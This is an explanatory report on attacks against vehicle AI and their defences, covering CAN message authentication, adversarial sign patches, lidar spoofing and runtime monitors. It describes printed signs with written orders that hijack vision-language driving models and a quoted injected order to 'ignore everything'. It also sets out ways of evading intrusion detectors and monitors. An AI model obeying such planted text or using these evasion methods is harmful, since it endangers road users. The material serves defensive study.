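| €500 devices, 2026 | Messages on the CAN bus | Its own software switched on FSD |
| Synacktiv in Vancouver, 2024 | A control unit and the CAN bus | Could send it false messages; no takeover reported |
| Tesla telematics unit, 2025 | The unit with the mobile connection | None shown |
| Pwn2Own Automotive, 2025 and 2026 | Mainly infotainment units and chargers | None shown |
| PerfektBlue, 2025 | Infotainment, over Bluetooth | None shown |

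Only the €500 devices changed what a driving computer did on the road, and they did it without running any code on it. The other cases are still a concern, because contestants stop when they have won the prize, whereas an intruder who controls the infotainment or telematics unit would next look for a way to send messages further into the car.

### Proving who sent a message

Message authentication lets a receiver detect messages from a false sender. AUTOSAR's standard for it, Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC), adds part of a counter to a message to show that the message is new. It also adds part of a message authentication code, which only a unit with the right secret key can compute.

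Suppose the driving computer sends the brakes a 4-byte request. A basic CAN message holds 8 bytes, which leaves 1 for the counter and 3 for the code. Both units have the same key and have stored 999 as the last counter value.

1. The driving computer raises its counter to 1,000. It computes a code over the message's identifier, the request and the number 1,000. The full code is 128 bits long, and the computer keeps 24 of them.
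2. It sends the request, the 24 bits and the last 8 bits of the counter. As 1,000 is 3 × 256 + 232, those 8 bits represent 232.
3. The brake unit looks for the next number above 999 that ends in the same 8 bits, and finds 1,000. It computes the code with its own copy of the key, gets the same 24 bits and accepts the request.
4. Someone records the message and sends it again when the counter has reached 1,500. The next number that fits is now 1,512. The brake unit computes the code with 1,512, gets a different result and ignores the message.

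An attacker without the key has to guess the 24-bit code, with a 1 in 16.8 million chance each time. A typical CAN bus can carry about 4,000 messages a second, so an attacker who filled it with guesses would succeed after 70 minutes on average. By then, the missing traffic would have triggered the car's warnings. If the brake unit stopped accepting requests after ten wrong codes, the chance of success would fall to about 1 in 1.7 million, but an attacker could then disable brake requests by sending ten wrong codes. Limiting the rate of attempts is therefore safer than a lockout, as it is with failed starts.

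SecOC would probably stop the €500 devices if it covered the messages they imitate, because the devices have no key. But Tesla couldn't easily add SecOC everywhere through a software update, because the sending units need secure key storage and the cheapest ones may have none. The authentication code and counter also take up half of each basic CAN message. Newer networks have more room. CAN FD, for example, carries up to 64 bytes per message.

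Sender and receiver share a key, so anyone who extracts it from either unit can imitate the other. In 2024 the security researcher Willem Melching published a way to extract the SecOC keys from the power steering of a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime. The units must also keep their counters through a flat battery, because if a counter restarts at an old value, old recorded messages become valid again.

A correct code shows only that the sender had the key, so an intruder who takes over a unit allowed to send braking requests can send false ones with correct codes.

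### Gateways and hypervisors

A gateway is a control unit that connects a car's separate networks and passes on only the messages on its list of allowed messages. It might let the infotainment unit read the car's speed but block anything from that unit that looks like a steering request. An intruder who has broken into the infotainment unit must then break into the gateway as well, or limit themselves to the messages it allows.

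A gateway has to let some messages through to the driving computer, because drivers use the touchscreen to switch driver assistance on and off and to choose its settings. Those messages are an obvious choice for an intruder to send. A gateway also can't filter traffic between two devices on the same wires, so it can't protect the driving computer from a module that an owner has plugged in on the computer's side of the gateway.

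The gateway's own software also needs protection. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering, throttle and brakes through its infotainment system. The infotainment processor could not send CAN messages, but the chip beside it could, and that chip accepted unsigned software. CHIP notes that poor separation between networks is still a recurring problem ten years later.

Separation gets harder when a maker saves money by running infotainment and driving software on one chip. A hypervisor, a small program that starts before both operating systems, then has to keep them apart. It gives each a share of the memory and sets up tables that translate every address a program uses into a physical location. The infotainment system's tables contain no entry for the driving system's memory, so its programs can't read or change that memory. A second set of tables restricts devices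 such as the network controller, which the infotainment system could otherwise use to write to the driving system's memory. The hypervisor also reserves processor time for the driving software so that infotainment programs can't delay braking.

A hypervisor is far smaller than an operating system and so easier to examine, but a flaw in it exposes everything on the chip. The two systems also share the memory chips and the connection to them, so heavy traffic from one can slow the other, and Rowhammer could flip bits across the boundary despite the tables. The systems normally exchange some data too, for instance to show the car's surroundings on the screen, and the driving software has to treat any data it receives this way as untrusted. Two separate chips are safer if the maker can afford them.

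### Detecting intruders on the network

An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic for messages that don't belong. It can use timing, because most CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals. If a unit sends its speed every 20 milliseconds, the bus carries 50 such messages a second. A device that adds false speeds at the same rate raises the total to 100, which a detector can detect within a fraction of a second. The system can also check for contradictory contents, such as a message that places the car in California when the satellite position is in Seoul.

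A careful attacker first silences the real unit, then sends false messages when that unit would have sent its own. Some detectors therefore measure the voltage on the wires, which differs slightly between transmitters. Temperature and age also change the voltage, so the detector has to keep adjusting its reference values, and a patient attacker may be able to shift them gradually. If the attacker has taken over the real unit, neither timing nor voltage will reveal the attack.

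False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. A bus with 2,000 messages a second carries 7.2 million an hour. If the detector wrongly flags one in a million, the driver gets about seven false alarms an hour. Makers can require several suspicious messages in a row before the car reacts, but this can miss an attack, which may need only one forged message to switch a function on.

Tesla responded to the unlocking devices with large-scale intrusion detection. According to Electrek, it searched the cars' logs for abnormal behaviour. Comparing logs from many cars lets the company spot patterns that would mean little in a single car, but the method depends on complete logs reaching Tesla. The Seoul suspects had exchanged advice on keeping the activation out of their cars' records, and industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's blocking updates had only limited effect.

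## How well do deceptive inputs work against real driving systems?

Deceptive inputs often fool research models but are much less reliable against production cars. In the first large test on such cars, 28 of 30 attempts to hide a traffic sign had no effect, while the other two worked every time. Fake signs have been more effective. The most alarming results, such as a vehicle driving into an obstacle that its laser sensor no longer detected, come from research vehicles and simulators.

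### How a small change misleads a network

Let x be a camera image, written as a list of brightness values, and f(x) the model's answer. In the strict sense, an adversarial input is x + d, where the size of the change d is at most e and

f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives this definition more generally. A common measure of d is the largest change to any single brightness value. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

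Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output because an image contains so many values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a million brightness values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. It adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each value by 0.03 lowers those with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. This reduces the total by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by only about 0.03.

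For small changes, a real network behaves roughly like a sum. Yan and Yin describe a method that finds the direction in which to change each value, then changes them all by e in one step. A stronger method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each. Both methods require the model's weights. An attacker without them can send images to the model and observe its answers, or design the change on a different model and test whether it also works on the target.

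On the road, an attacker can't set pixel brightness directly and has to change the scene in a way that works from many positions. At 30 metres a sign covers only 1/36 as many pixels as at 5 metres, so fine detail disappears. The viewing angle shifts as the car approaches, sunlight and headlights alter the colours, and printers can't reproduce every shade. Attackers therefore test a pattern on a computer at many random sizes and angles and adjust it until it works well on average. They also stop trying to make the change invisible, and may use a sticker that looks nothing like the surface it covers, as long as people take it for graffiti.

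Attackers have several ways to get a deceptive input to the car:

- They can print a patch and stick it on a real sign to hide it, or put up a poster that the car mistakes for a sign. This is cheap, and the pattern stays in place.
- They can project or flash an image and switch it off before anyone investigates. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues made a Tesla on Autopilot stop for a stop sign that appeared for about half a second on a digital billboard. Projected patterns are hard to see in bright sunlight, for cameras as well as people.
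- They can shine laser pulses at a car's lidar so that it measures false distances.
- They can disturb a sensor's hardware. Sound at the right pitch can make the motion sensor in a stabilised camera report shaking, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it. Electromagnetic interference acts on the electronics. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used it against lidars and found that it can affect the receiver and the parts that steer the beam, even in units that had undergone strict testing for interference.
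- They can write words on a sign for a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and may treat the words as an instruction.

### Stickers on real signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patches on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025. The cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which car gave which result.

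Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, called RP2, SIB and FTE, that hide a sign from the car. All three had been reported to work on models other than the one used to design the pattern, which an attacker needs when the car's model is secret. They designed the patterns for each attack on two public models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five functions to attack. Five functions, three attacks and two public models give 30 combinations.

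The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not show the sign on its display when the driver needed it. Without a patch, every car showed every sign.

With a patch, two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three passes and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and no attack succeeded against that car's speed-limit function.

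The originally reported success rates were a poor guide to how the attacks performed on production cars. FTE had the highest reported rate but failed in all ten of its combinations, while RP2 had the lowest and succeeded in one. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the inventors had not published their code, but faulty copies are unlikely to explain the mismatch. On the models used in the original papers, two of the copies did about as well as the originals and the third did much better.

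Three failed passes are weak evidence that a given attack doesn't work, because an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. But it is almost impossible that all 28 combinations failed by bad luck. Wang and colleagues also claim that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

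### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues think much of the difference arises because the cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. To test this, they showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

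Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each of them with probability p, independently of the rest. To hide the sign, the attack must work every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it:

probability of hiding a sign = pⁿ

A fake sign needs to work only once:

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the attacker hides a sign about 35% of the time but fakes one almost 100% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because a patch that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 19 metres too. This makes hiding easier and faking harder than calculated.

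The number of chances depends on the distance d at which the car can first detect the sign, its speed v and the time t it needs to store a detection:

n = d ÷ (v × t)

Suppose a car driving at 30 mph (48 km/h) can detect a sign from 30 metres. If storing a detection takes one second, n is about 2.2, and a patch with p = 0.9 hides the sign 79% of the time. If storing it takes 0.05 seconds, n is about 45, and the same patch succeeds about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues established only that one second was long enough for the three cars with a memory, so they averaged their calculations over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three common speeds.

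They applied the formula to new outdoor measurements on research models. The per-frame column in the table gives the average share of camera frames in which the patch hid a stop sign from a model the attacker knows, over distances up to 30 metres. The last column gives the calculated chance that the patch hides the sign for the whole approach.

| Attack | Success on other models, original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars | Success per frame, known model | Success over the whole approach |
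|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

A patch that works poorly at one distance does badly over the whole approach. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would detect and store it. SIB, which can also fake signs, had a calculated chance of success of 87.6% for faking a sign and 45.1% for hiding one.

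Memory can't be the whole explanation. One car did not appear to remember a stop sign after 20 seconds, but all six attacks on it failed. The cars were also driven slowly, which gave them far more chances to detect the sign than they would have in normal traffic. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but just over two at 30 mph. The test may underestimate how well a patch would hide a sign on a real street.

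### Fake signs that look like street art

Fake signs have since worked on production cars too. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that people take for street art or advertising but detectors classify as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

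The researchers drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past the pictures ten times in each situation. They placed the pictures either straight ahead or to one side, and moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat checked the displays. In 97% of passes, the car showed the sign the picture was meant to imitate, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning that children may be crossing. The researchers left stop signs out of this test because one of the cars can't recognise them.

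One outdoor study tested fake stop and speed limit signs on research models. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The fake speed limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. The average success rate across both signs and all conditions was 83.3%.

These pictures work because people and detectors rely on different features. When the researchers generated stop signs without the word STOP, only 19% of people recognised them, but detectors still recognised them in 82% of images. The disguise is imperfect. Of 121 people shown the pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

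The tests on production cars recorded only what the display showed, and a driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on a motorway will presumably ignore it. Ma and colleagues examined the effect on driving only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs but never for fakes made by older methods. The older fakes worked only at short range, which left the car too little time to react.

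### False lidar returns at driving speed

A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. An attacker who sends stronger pulses into the sensor can create a false object, or hide a real one by overwhelming its returns. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the measurements that remain after such jamming as nearly random noise, from which software can't recover the scene.

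Until recently, researchers had shown lidar spoofing only in laboratories or on vehicles moving at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues spoofed the lidar on a real car travelling at up to 60 km/h on a private road. A person drove the car, which had the lidar on its roof, while a roadside device found the lidar from up to 110 metres away and kept a laser aimed at it. The attack targeted a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane.

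At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the lidar maker's detection software in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed. If the computer needs a second to react, the car travels 17 metres before it starts to brake, so detecting the pedestrian at 20 metres would be too late.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting to check that a return comes from their own pulses. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and reject returns with the wrong gap. Manufacturers introduced this feature to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Sato and colleagues designed a variant of their attack to get past it and tested that variant at 60 km/h on a lidar with the feature.

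| Distance from the pedestrian | Hidden during the attack | Missed without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |

Beyond 40 metres, the attack clearly works. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detection software missed the pedestrian no more often with the attack than without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at close range mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar light it needs for timing. But because the software was so poor at detecting the pedestrian even without an attack, the close-range measurements provide little evidence of how well fingerprinting protects a car.

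They also attacked a self-driving development vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable mock car without the attack, but hit it at 5 km/h during the attack. In another test, the attack made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h for a wall that didn't exist. Creating a false object like this requires predicting exactly when the lidar scans each point, so newer lidars that randomise their timing resist it.

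The vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone, so the crash doesn't show what would happen to a car that also uses cameras. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the steps from a spoofed lidar to a collision. One condition is that the computer must give lidar more weight than the other sensors when it combines their data. Sato and colleagues point out that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar. Lidar spoofing doesn't affect Teslas because they drive by camera.

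Other researchers have attacked the car's estimate of its own position, which often comes from matching lidar measurements to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a real-world attack of this kind on a moving robot. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, made the attack work in cities and indoors, where the many distinctive features had often defeated earlier versions. They also found that motion sensors, which most such vehicles already carry, can expose the attack, because the lidar data then shows movement that the motion sensors don't detect. An attacker may not need a laser, since *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors can redirect a lidar's own beam to add or remove objects. The paper includes real-world measurements and tests in the CARLA simulator.

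Better sensors could block much of this. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a lidar chip that varies the strength of its pulses as well as their timing, so that an attacker has to match both parts of this fingerprint. Its designers argue that the check belongs in the sensor, because software further along can't stop the sensor from producing a false measurement. But Sato and colleagues warn that more elaborate fingerprints may need more laser power, which eye safety limits.

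### Written instructions

A conventional sign detector recognizes a fixed list of signs and ignores any other text. A vision-language model can read any text in view, and researchers found early on that such models tend to give more weight to a label than to the object it is attached to. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images cut the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average.

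*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on vehicles that uses signs with written orders. Simply showing an order often fails. When the researchers showed a sign saying "Proceed" to DriveLM, a research driving system, it correctly stopped for pedestrians on a crossing, but it drove on when the same word was in different colours. They therefore wrote a program that searches for the most effective combination of wording, colour, size and position, using many images of a scene so that one sign works from different viewpoints.

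The signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases against DriveLM on a computer and in at least 87% against a real robotic vehicle in the best setting. They worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. Neither target was a production car, and the attacker had to know the general instructions given to the model and test signs on it beforehand. Makers could keep outsiders from seeing the instructions or testing the model, but a thief who examines a stolen computer board on a bench might still be able to do both.

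Text in a scene can also make a model reason for longer before it acts, which could be as dangerous in traffic as a wrong answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies this attack on robots. Patterns without words seem less effective so far. In *PhysPatch* (2025), a patch made GPT-4o report a speed-limit sign in 35% of 100 images, compared with 30% for the best earlier method.

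Some similar-sounding results depend on changing the text inside the computer. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) inserted an order to ignore everything and answer "HAHA" into a driving model's instructions, and the model's behaviour collapsed. To do this, an attacker would first have to get into the infotainment system, a phone app or the maker's servers.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested milder changes to the input of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning. They corrupted only the text command, not the camera images, by changing capitals, scrambling words and introducing wrong letters, as a faulty speech-recognition system might. In simulations of 50 recorded scenes, with one random corruption at each step, the car strayed noticeably further from the correct path in up to 72% of runs, and the meaning of the written reasoning changed in up to 62%.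 The paper's headline figure of 89% for reasoning comes from a separate test on recorded data, where the attacker could try many corruptions and needed only one to succeed.

Collisions also became more frequent, though not every departure from the path is a crash. Because the corruptions were random, these results are at least as much evidence about the models' reliability as about their security. Filtering the text with simple rules removed much of the problem. Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. The reasoning could look normal while the car went the wrong way, so it is a poor warning signal.

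### Evidence from production cars

Printed patterns can make some production cars omit a real sign from the display or show one that isn't there. It is unknown whether they would also make those cars brake or speed, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested it. Of the experiments described here, only the 2020 billboard test changed how a production car drove, and Tesla has since replaced the hardware and software.

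The lidar attacks were tested with real sensors at real driving speeds, but the detection software came from research or from the lidar's maker. There are no results for written instructions on any production car, which calls for caution because the models are new and few outsiders can test them in a car. Fake signs are the most pressing problem. They work on cars already on the road and require no knowledge of the car's AI model, and a memory feature that makers presumably added to help drivers makes the attack easier.

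None of these attacks changes the car's software, with the partial exception of those that first break in to alter a text command. A car that brakes for a painted panda still passes secure boot. Its attestation lists only approved programs, its weights match their hashes, and its braking request carries a correct authentication code because the genuine computer sent it. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks, notes that standard cybersecurity defences have difficulty detecting an attack on the physical measurement. Detecting one requires examining the measurement or the model's response to it.

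## How does a runtime monitor detect that a learned model is going wrong?

A runtime monitor computes a number from the model's input, internal state or output, and raises an alarm if the number is outside the range found in normal driving. The main difficulty is false alarms. A car that takes 20 pictures a second processes 72,000 an hour, so a monitor that flags one normal picture in a thousand would raise a false alarm more than once a minute.

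### Checking the input

The simplest monitors measure a few general properties of the camera image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for aircraft, described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. It computes an image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges, and flags the image if any of the four values is extreme compared with those of the training images. This works well for fog or a failing camera, but the monitor will usually miss a lorry lying on its side in good light.

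An autoencoder can respond to the content of the picture. It is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on ordinary driving images only. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities, such as the fact that cars have wheels at the bottom. It should therefore rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The monitor's score is the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

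reconstruction error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a brightness value in the original, yᵢ is the same value in the copy, and n is the number of values.

Averaging makes this score insensitive to small objects. If a sticker covers 1% of the image and the squared error is 0.1 throughout the sticker, the average rises by only 0.001. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, adds that the method is less accurate for images near the edge of what the training data cover. A monitor would be most useful for those images, because obvious failures, such as a camera going black, are easy to notice without one.

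### Checking the internal state

As a network processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of intermediate values, called activations. Engineers can run the training images through the network, record the activations of one layer and calculate their average, μ. They also calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. For a new image with activations h, the Mahalanobis distance is

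D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This measures how far the new activations are from the average, taking into account what kind of variation is normal.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b. In training, each had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation was 0.8, so when one was high the other usually was too. The formula then becomes

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × a × b + b²) ÷ (1 − 0.8²)

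One image gives a = 2 and b = 2:

D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 4.4, so D ≈ 2.1

Another gives a = 2 and b = −2:

D² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 40, so D ≈ 6.3

The two images are the same straight-line distance from the average, and neither a nor b is very unusual by itself. The second image has the higher score because its a is high while its b is low, which hardly ever happened in training. With a threshold of 4, only the second image would raise an alarm. A real layer has hundreds of activations or more. Engineers often calculate a separate average for each type of object and use the distance to the nearest one.

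Other monitors check the model's activation patterns. Some record which neurons were active for each training image and flag combinations that never occurred. Dario and colleagues used a variant that records the lowest and highest value of each activation when the model was right. These ranges form a box, and the monitor flags any result with an activation outside it.

This is fast because it only compares numbers, but one large box can accept unusual combinations of activations. In the example above, a box from −3 to 3 for each activation would contain both images, including the one with the unusual combination. Dario and colleagues therefore grouped the activations first and drew a smaller box around each group.

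### Checking the output

A network that sorts objects into types ends with a raw score z for each type. The usual measure of confidence turns these scores into shares that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

confidence = e^(largest z) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

The energy score uses the same sum without dividing by it:

energy = −ln Σ e^(zⱼ)

Lower energy means a more familiar input. Suppose a network chooses between a stop sign, a speed limit and no sign. Its raw scores are 9, 4 and 2 for one image and 5, 0 and −2 for another. The confidence is 99.2% both times, because it depends only on the differences between the scores, but the energy is −9.0 for the first image and −5.0 for the second. Networks tend to give higher raw scores to the kinds of object they were trained on, so the energy suggests that the second image is less familiar.

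Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores in which plain confidence did best overall, though no score was best for every model and dataset. Confidence did best even though networks are often very confident when they are wrong. An attacker can mislead both confidence and energy scores by raising the raw score for the wrong answer, which makes the network more confident and lowers its energy.

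Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This multiplies the computing needed, and Hodge and colleagues consider such estimates insufficient for most safety-critical systems at runtime. However, the method also works for models that output a path. Confidence and energy scores require a list of types to choose from, which a model that goes directly from camera images to a path may not have.

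### Checking the scene

Some monitors compare the model's results with other information about the same scene. Neighbouring cameras have overlapping views, so a pedestrian in the overlap should appear in both images. If a laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar, the pedestrian should still be visible to the camera.

A monitor can also check whether the model's output is consistent between successive frames. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car moves 0.7 metres between frames, so a parked van 30 metres ahead should be 29.3 metres away in the next one. If the model instead reports that the van has moved 5 metres sideways, the van would have to be travelling at 360 km/h. Dario and colleagues list monitors that check for objects of impossible size, objects that vanish and labels that keep changing.

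These checks don't require examples of earlier failures, but ordinary scenes can break their rules too. A child who runs out from behind a van seems to appear from nowhere, and low sun can blind a camera while the lidar works normally. When two sensors disagree, one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal which one.

Deceptive objects can also pass consistency checks. A picture of a speed-limit sign on the back of a van is a physical object, so every camera that can see it will record it, and it moves exactly as the van does. Fake signs of this kind have worked on production cars, and consistency checks would do little to stop them unless the car also compared the sign with a map.

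### Unfamiliar, wrong or attacked

A monitor might check for unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or deliberate attacks. Any of these can occur without the others, though researchers often treat them as the same problem.

| Scene | Like the training data? | Read correctly? | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lorry on its side, which the model treats as an obstacle | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary pedestrian at dusk, whom the model misses | Yes | No | No |
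| A stop sign with a patch that hides it from the model | Mostly | No | Yes |
| A stop sign with a patch that has no effect | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

The safety of people in and around the car depends on whether the model's output is right, but a monitor can't check this directly because the car has no correct answer to compare it with. Most monitors instead measure how unfamiliar the input is, since that requires only the training data.

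An unfamiliar input is only a rough sign that a model is going wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Its monitor may raise an alarm under a black ceiling, although the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with the task. A monitor can also miss an unfamiliar object that shares its shape and texture with a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues also object to papers that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

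Dario and colleagues propose a clearer division into three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended, such as daylight or a certain range of speeds. The second looks for inputs that are within those conditions but unlike the training data. The third examines the model's activations or outputs for signs of an error. They put adversarial attacks in the third category, treating them as inputs that look familiar but that the model gets wrong. That description fits tiny changes to pixels better than a large sticker or a blurred picture, which may also look unfamiliar.

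They tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle, and the other two were the monitor of four image properties and the monitor with boxes. The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. All figures below are shares of the whole set.

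| Monitor | Errors it let through | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal state | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together stopped almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. However, the combination rejected 40.8% of the pictures, and the model had been wrong on only 24% of those. Rejecting pictures at random would have given about 20%, the model's overall error rate. By the same calculation, the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors in this test. The internal-state monitor was clearly better, since the model had been wrong on about 38% of the pictures it rejected.

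The results changed when the researchers artificially degraded the pictures. In the thickest fog, the model still found the runway in 71% of the pictures, but the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 94% of those correct results. With the strongest random noise, the model got 82% of the pictures wrong. The internal-state monitor caught only about one in 17 of these errors, while the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every picture.

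A runway is a simpler target than a street, and the researchers also counted a result as wrong when the model found the runway but outlined it too inaccurately. The percentages therefore won't carry over to cars, but monitors in cars will probably face the same difficulty. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Three attacks on a simulated car

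A monitor aimed only at attacks can do much better, at least on the attacks it was designed for. The best example is the detector that Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, built after measuring how three camera attacks affect driving. They used two research systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both turn camera and lidar data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The attacks changed only the camera images:

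- Blur imitated the sound attack on stabilised cameras.
- Ghost objects were small changes to the pixels that make object detectors report things that aren't there.
- Coloured strips across the picture imitated electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits.

The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

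The table gives the scores for the blur, the weaker version of the ghost objects and the strongest interference.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every frame | 23.4 | 70 |
| Ghost objects | Every 4th | 1.13 | 70 |
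| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Under continuous camera blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route, even though its lidar was working normally throughout. A second sensor evidently doesn't protect a car if the model has learned to rely on the camera and nothing checks the two sensors against each other.

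The other results are harder to interpret. Strong interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but the same interference in every fourth frame left it with a perfect score. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine interference tests but 74.24 without any attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

An attack is unlikely to have improved the driving. Sahu and colleagues note that a slight change in one command alters how the surrounding traffic behaves, so no two runs are the same. They used a single route of 1,130 metres, and most of the scores match a whole number of offences, which suggests that they ran each setting once. If so, a single collision with a vehicle would lower a setting's score by 40 points. The collapse under continuous blur is too large and consistent to be luck, but differences of 30 or 40 points may mean little.

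### A detector without a single error

The detector works outside the driving system and needs only the camera images:

1. It takes the pictures from the left, centre and right cameras, together with the three from the previous frame.
2. A small network reduces each picture to 64 numbers.
3. The next stage compares the three cameras, whose views overlap.
4. Another stage compares the current frame with the previous one.
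5. The last stage labels the current pictures as normal, blurred, containing ghost objects or showing interference.

The researchers trained the new detector on 11,210 labelled pairs of frames from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It labelled every test pair correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best rival method, CyberDet. The new detector took 0.16 milliseconds per pair on a workstation graphics card, negligible compared with the 50 milliseconds between frames. Hodge and colleagues complain that very few papers on such detectors report computing times.

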